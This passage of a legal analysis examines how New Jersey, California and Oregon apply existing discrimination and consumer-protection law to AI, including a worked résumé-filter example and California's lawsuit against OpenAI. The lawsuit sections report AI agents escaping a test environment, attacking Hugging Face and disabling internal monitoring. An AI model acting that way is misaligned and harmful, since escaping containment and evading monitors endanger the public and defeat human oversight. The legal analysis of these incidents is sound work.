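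The sharpest dispute was over the phrase "equally effective". The state's apartment association warned that a landlord could lose because a less discriminatory alternative existed, even if it cost far more. Other business groups argued that federal employment law, which New Jersey courts often follow, requires an alternative to work as well as the challenged practice. They had some support in *Wards Cove*, a 1989 US Supreme Court decision that used the phrase. DCR answered that Congress had since told courts to apply the law as it stood the day before that decision, and that no court had adopted the phrase in a case under the LAD. DCR added that an alternative must still actually serve the business's interest, but need not do so equally well in every respect. DCR deleted the phrase, but its comparison with federal standards in the adoption notice still contains it, apparently as a leftover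 from the draft.

The state's press release, published in Insider NJ as *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (2025), says that the rule creates no additional liability. The law firm Morgan Lewis largely agrees in *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025), but expects DCR to focus its enforcement on AI hiring tools, among other screening practices. They are right that the rule codifies existing law on disparate impact in general, but the duty to check a vendor's product is harder to find in the older cases, and DCR itself calls it an "affirmative requirement". DCR also conceded that deleting "equally effective" changes the analysis of alternatives, if only "minimally".

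DCR published frequently asked questions about the rule in March 2026. According to *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (Boudjalis, 2026), a consultancy's guide for employers, DCR listed automated tools that employers have not adequately tested among the possible sources of unlawful disparate impact. Boudjalis disagrees with DCR about federal law. She writes that under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, an alternative generally has to match the challenged practice in validity, cost and efficiency, so an employer that passes the federal test could still fail New Jersey's.

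### A résumé filter that costs less

An invented example shows what the deleted words were worth. Suppose that 200 women and 200 men apply for jobs at a company, and its résumé filter passes 60 of the women and 100 of the men. The ratio of the two pass rates is

30% ÷ 50% = 0.60.

Federal agencies have a benchmark for such ratios in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978. They generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. Another filter on the market would pass 84 of the women and 100 of the men, a ratio of

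42% ÷ 50% = 0.84.

It costs $15,000 more a year, and the company would have 24 more people to interview.

A rejected woman who complains under the LAD must first prove the disparate impact, and the pass rates are good evidence of it. The company must then prove that its filter is job-related and consistent with a legitimate business necessity. If the filter just looks for people who resemble the current staff, the company will probably lose at this step. If the company succeeds, the applicant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest. The costlier filter would qualify if it also finds people who can do the job. Under the June 2024 draft, the company could have argued that a more expensive filter was not "equally effective". That argument is now much weaker, because DCR says an alternative may be somewhat less efficient or more costly. The rule does not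 specify how much more a business must be willing to pay.

If a landlord's tenant-screening tool produces the same pass rates, the rejected tenant has to prove only the disparate impact. The landlord must prove both that the tool is necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. So if nobody in either case knows about the costlier filter, the employer can win because the applicant has not identified an alternative, while the landlord can lose because he has not ruled one out. The landlord may describe the options he considered, but DCR will not accept the search alone as proof that no alternative exists. DCR justifies the difference partly by pointing out that landlords know far more about their own screening than tenants do. It also cites the 2004 appeals court decision, which placed this burden on the defendant, although that defendant was a government body.

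The four-fifths benchmark does not decide either case. If only 20 women and 20 men had applied and the filter had passed 6 of the women and 10 of the men, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the gap would be about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. Statisticians usually look for about 2 standard errors, and with 200 applicants of each sex the gap is about 4.1. The costlier filter's ratio of 0.84 is above the benchmark, but with 2,000 applicants of each sex the gap would be about 5 standard errors, and a woman could use it to challenge that filter too.

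DCR refused to put any numerical threshold in the rule, because businesses might read it as a level below which discrimination is allowed. The rule does incorporate the Uniform Guidelines by reference for hiring and for contractors' selection of bids, but not for housing. Even where the Guidelines apply, DCR treats them as non-binding guidance, and the rule prevails if the two conflict.

### California's narrower protection outside work and housing

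In California's general advisory, Bonta's office relies on the Fair Employment and Housing Act, which covers intentional discrimination and disparate impact in employment and housing. The act also reaches some vendors more directly than New Jersey's guidance does. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can itself be liable under the act if it has at least five employees and carries out activities that the act regulates. The defendant ran medical screenings of job applicants. A company that screens résumés for an employer is in a similar position, but one that only licenses software for the employer to run is less like the defendant in *Raines*.

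In other areas, California's protection depends more on intent. The Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to businesses of every kind but generally requires proof of intentional discrimination, except in disability claims based on federal law. Section 11135 of the Government Code covers disparate impact, but only in programs the state runs or funds.

California's healthcare advisory warns against using past insurance claims to decide who gets care, because this may again disadvantage patients who have had little access to care. New Jersey's guidance describes an actual case in which hospitals allocated extra care with a tool that estimated patients' health risks from their expected medical spending. Black patients with serious needs had spent less than white patients, so the tool underestimated their risks. In California, a hospital with state funding could be liable for using such a tool even if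 it meant no harm. A private clinic without state funding might not be liable unless someone could prove intent or use another statute.

The same gap affects shops and some lenders. A store whose facial recognition keeps misidentifying customers in religious headwear faces a disparate-impact claim in New Jersey, but a customer in California would generally have to prove that the store intended to discriminate. A similar problem arises when a lender's model charges one ethnic group more for car loans, because California's Fair Employment and Housing Act covers housing finance but not car finance. Bonta's office could try to challenge either practice as "unfair" under the UCL, but the meaning of "unfair" is in dispute.

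### Oregon's single paragraph

Oregon's guidance has one paragraph on discrimination, based on the Oregon Equality Act. Its example is a rental management company whose AI mortgage approval system, trained on biased historical data, consistently refuses loans to qualified applicants from certain neighborhoods or ethnic backgrounds. Rental companies do not normally approve mortgages, so the example seems to combine a landlord and a lender. It still illustrates how an AI tool trained on biased data can discriminate, but the department does not explain whether the state must prove intent or who must prove that a better system existed.

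The department could have made a stronger case by citing section 659A.425 of the Oregon Revised Statutes, which allows a court to find housing discrimination when a neutral policy, including a screening criterion, harms a protected group more than people generally. The court must consider the policy's business purpose and whether less discriminatory alternatives exist. The statute would cover much tenant-screening software, and it could also apply to the rental company that may fall outside the UTPA.

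### The federal retreat

New Jersey's guidance relies on federal documents, some of which have been removed or replaced. For its claim about vendors, the office cites two documents on AI in hiring from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The EEOC removed both from its website in January 2025, the same month New Jersey published its guidance. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced another source, a 2024 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI.

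The EEOC has since decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". In October 2026, the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). New Jersey's AI guidance does not cite the 2012 guidance, and the state's rule has its own provisions on criminal history.

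None of this repeals the LAD, which DCR says protects residents "independent of changes in Federal law". New Jersey's courts have long been willing to depart from federal precedent when interpreting it. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025), Platkin and DCR's new director, Yolanda Melville, said the state's disparate impact rule would reinforce civil rights while the federal government was reconsidering disparate impact.

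The Uniform Guidelines are a harder case because New Jersey's rule incorporates them. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, and the agency said the change would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. But DCR has promised to apply them to the same extent as the EEOC and other federal agencies do, so their status in New Jersey is unclear if the EEOC stops applying them. An applicant could still prove disparate impact with pass rates and ordinary statistics.

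A constitutional challenge would be more serious. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the federal executive branch, told the EEOC that its interpretation of disparate impact under Title VII was unconstitutional. The office reasoned that employers who fear liability for unequal outcomes will discriminate by race to avoid them, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says the opinion would also require complainants to identify an equally effective alternative, taking cost into account. The applicant who proposes the costlier résumé filter as an alternative would then probably lose.

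The opinion is about federal law, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that it does not have the force of law. However, the Constitution's equal protection guarantee also binds New Jersey, and business groups had already used a similar argument against the state's rule. They warned that employers would consider race to avoid statistical disparities, contrary to the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. DCR replied that the decision concerned higher education and did not address state anti-discrimination law. If courts accepted the business groups' argument, they could strike down disparate-impact liability for race under the LAD. Claims of intentional discrimination and for reasonable accommodation would remain.

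## Where the claim is limited, disputed and tested in court

None of the three offices claims that existing law makes new AI statutes unnecessary. Oregon and New Jersey describe problems that their statutes don't solve. California's office describes no such problems, but its general advisory lists new laws that fill gaps in the old ones.

### What the offices concede

The Oregon Department of Justice acknowledges that the state may have no laws "with the heading 'AI'" and tells businesses that the legislature might consider AI bills in 2025. Rosenblum called the guidance a starting point, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon attorney general issues advice to businesses on use of AI* (2024). In 2025, the legislature barred AI systems from using titles such as "registered nurse". A chatbot that posed as a nurse to sell a health service would probably have violated the UTPA already,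 but the new law also applies when nobody is selling anything.

More importantly, the department concedes that when even a tool's makers cannot explain its answer, "accountability becomes limited" and consumers have no clear way to challenge a mistake. The OCPA lets people opt out of some automated profiling, but the department cites no statute that entitles them to an explanation.

The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General concedes that discrimination by automated tools can be difficult to detect, because a tool's work may be invisible and poorly understood. Two of its examples show why. In one, the EEOC accused iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, of programming its hiring software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. According to the EEOC, one applicant got an interview only after she reapplied with a later birth date. In the other, Bloomberg journalists tested a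 résumé-screening tool on equally qualified applicants with different names. It ranked Asian women first for a financial analyst job more than twice as often as Black men. The journalists found that pattern by comparing many results, which a real applicant cannot do because she sees only her own rejection.

The office recommends that companies audit their tools and notify the people those tools assess, but both steps are voluntary. The LAD can therefore prohibit a great deal of discrimination that nobody ever discovers, though the office does not say so.

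In California, the new AI statutes that Bonta's office lists in its general advisory are evidence of gaps in existing law. One requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Another requires large providers to mark AI-generated content and offer a free tool for detecting it. Two more restrict digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of a person's voice or likeness. One protects performers from vague contract terms that would let a replica replace them, and the other protects dead celebrities. Another law requires prerecorded sales calls to disclose an artificial voice, even if the caller misrepresents nothing.

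Most of these laws impose duties even on companies that have deceived nobody. For instance, a developer that says nothing about its training data has not obviously broken the UCL, but it may now break the disclosure law. Legislatures sometimes pass redundant laws, so the list does not prove that the old statutes failed in every case.

New statutes can also be easier to challenge. Bonta's office notes in its advisory that courts had halted two new laws on deceptive election content. A federal judge struck down both in August 2025, one because it conflicted with the federal law that shields online platforms and the other on free-speech grounds. A general ban on deceptive business practices is less open to such challenges because the Constitution gives little protection to false advertising.

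### How lawyers and policy writers read the guidance

Lawyers disagree about how much the offices added to existing law. Ogletree Deakins writes in *New Jersey Division on Civil Rights Issues New Guidance on ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’* (National Law Review, 2025) that the New Jersey guidance imposes no new obligations on employers. The best argument for this reading is that the LAD prohibits discrimination by any means, so an employer has the same duties before and after buying software.

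McDermott Will & Schulte sees California's advisories as more expansive. The firm notes that Bonta's office expects companies to understand how their AI systems are trained and what risks they pose to individuals, competition, the public and the environment. The firm is right that this goes beyond a summary of existing duties, since consumer-protection law doesn't obviously require a shop to study its chatbot's environmental impact. Ogletree was writing about New Jersey, not California, so both firms can be right.

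The law firm Orrick predicted in *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) that state attorneys general would "fill in the void" with consumer-protection suits as the Trump administration rolled back federal AI policy. The lawsuits of 2026 have largely matched this prediction. Orrick also noted that new state AI laws often give attorneys general the power to enforce them, so an office can use both old and new statutes.

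People also disagree about whether general law is enough. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) that governments should first use existing consumer-protection, civil rights and product liability law. His best point is that regulators can't predict which uses of AI will cause harm, and rules written in advance may block useful products. General law lets companies experiment and holds them responsible when something goes wrong.

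In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil points out the weakness of waiting for harm. If an AI system caused a large enough catastrophe, no court could make the developer pay for it, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter the developer enough. Weil therefore proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse. Thierer's approach suits a false discount or a misleading chatbot, where a court can remedy most of the harm afterwards, but it is much less convincing for an accident that could shut down hospitals.

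### Whether federal law could override the states

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could make much of this debate irrelevant. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws regulating AI for ten years. According to his office, Bonta wrote to congressional leaders several times to oppose the ban, arguing that states could respond more flexibly to a fast-changing technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

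The House text allowed a state to enforce a requirement under a law of general application only if the requirement applied in the same way to comparable systems that did not use AI. It also exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. Oregon could probably still have sued over a chatbot's false promise, because it would treat such a promise in an ordinary computer program the same way. But if California had used the UCL to impose a testing duty on AI developers alone, the ban might have blocked it. The ban might also have blocked any parts of New Jersey's later rule on disparate impact that single out automated hiring tools.

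President Trump tried another approach in December 2025. In an executive order, he directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a bill to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. This one neither lists general consumer-protection statutes among its targets nor expressly exempts them. In it, Trump also criticizes Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination for pressing developers to avoid unequal outcomes. The administration could make a similar complaint about New Jersey's rule.

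Congress could still settle whether states can apply existing law to AI. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive AI bill was before Congress in November 2026, with support from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. If Congress overrides state AI laws, the answer will depend largely on whether it protects general statutes outright or, as the House did in 2025, only when they treat AI and other software alike.

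### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta tested the claim most ambitiously on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The title of Bonta's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), recalls his statement about the advisories almost two years earlier.

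The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its caption that were not written for AI, the UCL and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officers act against a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water.

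#### The deception theory

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He claims it actually removed safeguards deliberately during testing, broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also accuses the company of hiding the scale of the problem. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

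This is close to ordinary false advertising, but the statements were about research, not a product on sale. OpenAI could argue that they were not advertising and that the Constitution protects them as free speech. But in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a company's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, because they were factual claims about its own business aimed at customers. That ruling helps Bonta if he can show that OpenAI's statements were also meant to win customers.

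He will also need specific statements, such as a claim of constant monitoring, which can be checked against OpenAI's records. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards may be too vague to prove false. A court may also ask whether somebody choosing a chatbot would care how the company tests its unreleased models, and after July 2026 it is easier to argue that they would.

#### The nuisance theory

The nuisance claim does not depend on anyone having been deceived. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against a company's unsafe experiments. Barmann reports that Bonta fears escaped agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks.

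California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors when they knew it was dangerous. Bonta's case is simpler in one respect, because OpenAI ran the agents itself, whereas other people had applied the paint. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it did not want nuisance law used to regulate products.

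Bonta's main difficulty is showing harm to the public. A public nuisance in California must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI could describe that as a wrong against one company and its customers. Bonta can point to the other incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these include agents reaching employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. But much of the danger he describes is in the future, and a court is likely to want good evidence that it is probable.

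At a press conference, Bonta said that "whether it's a car or a toy", the law forbids building or testing dangerous things without proper safeguards. But cars and toys are subject to detailed federal safety standards as well as general law, so his comparison is at least as good an argument for an AI safety statute as for relying on existing law.

California does have a statute written for advanced AI, SB 53. Enacted in September 2025, it requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report certain incidents. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, though there is a separate category for some models that deceive their developers. A break-in at a software platform does not obviously qualify, so general law may cover an incident that SB 53 largely leaves out.

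#### What the state wants

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and abate the nuisance, which means removing the danger. He also wants OpenAI to pay restitution and give up any profits from the violations. For every violation of the UCL, he seeks $2,500 from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents and held both defendants responsible for each, the maximum would be

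80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

a trivial sum for OpenAI. But suppose that the court instead counted the people who received misleading statements, as the state's supreme court did in the encyclopedia case, and that Bonta proved there were a million of them. The maximum would then be

1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion.

The deception claim could therefore bring far larger penalties, while the nuisance claim is a more direct way to change how OpenAI tests its models.

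#### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The changes include more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access, Xinhua reports. In response to the request for abatement, OpenAI can argue that these changes have already removed the danger. Bonta can reply that agents used inside the company could disable its monitoring, which OpenAI reported in October and the complaint cites, according to Boone.

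Being singled out is rarely a legal defense, just as a driver cannot escape a speeding fine because others drove faster. The argument is stronger as a point about policy, because a judgment would bind only OpenAI, while a statute could set the same testing rules for all its competitors.

The case has barely begun. Bonta was still explaining it in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to answer a complaint after receiving it, so OpenAI's answer was not yet due on 5 December. Bonta's factual claims are allegations, and no court has yet confirmed that the UCL or nuisance law covers this kind of testing.

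If he wins, the result will go well beyond the examples in his office's 2025 advisory. Those mostly concern companies that sell AI or use it on customers, patients or job applicants, and none describes a public nuisance. In this case, OpenAI had not released the models in question, and Hugging Face was not attacked as a customer. The advisory also told developers to test their systems safely but lacked a legal basis for doing so. The nuisance claim could supply one, but only for testing that endangers the public, so it would not cover most companies that merely skip an audit.

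Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and complains that it sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. General law let his office ask questions, but OpenAI had no general duty to tell the public about every escape. Without a law requiring such reports, an attorney general may learn of an incident only when the victim or the developer reveals it.

### Lawsuits in other states

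The Florida Attorney General used these theories against OpenAI before Bonta did. In June 2026, he sued under the state's consumer-protection statute, asked the court to abate a public nuisance, and sought to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits. They mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. Montana also sues under its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just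 one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

These cases are closer to the advisories' examples than Bonta's is, because they concern what a company told people about a product they used. They also show that the idea has support in states with very different politics. But counting Florida's, the cases are before nine state courts, and a decision under Iowa's statute would not bind a judge in Oregon or New Jersey.

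Other attorneys general have so far only issued a warning over the Hugging Face attack. A coalition argued in a letter to OpenAI that the company may have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Oregon and New Jersey have used general law against a different kind of automated system. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the states accuse it of helping competing landlords use confidential data to coordinate prices. Oregon and California joined a federal antitrust suit against RealPage in August 2024, before any of the guidance appeared. New Jersey sued RealPage and several large landlords in April 2025 under both antitrust and consumer-fraud law. To win the antitrust claims, the states must prove that the landlords coordinated, but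 not that tenants were deceived. The need to prove coordination also limits Bonta's warning about pricing software.
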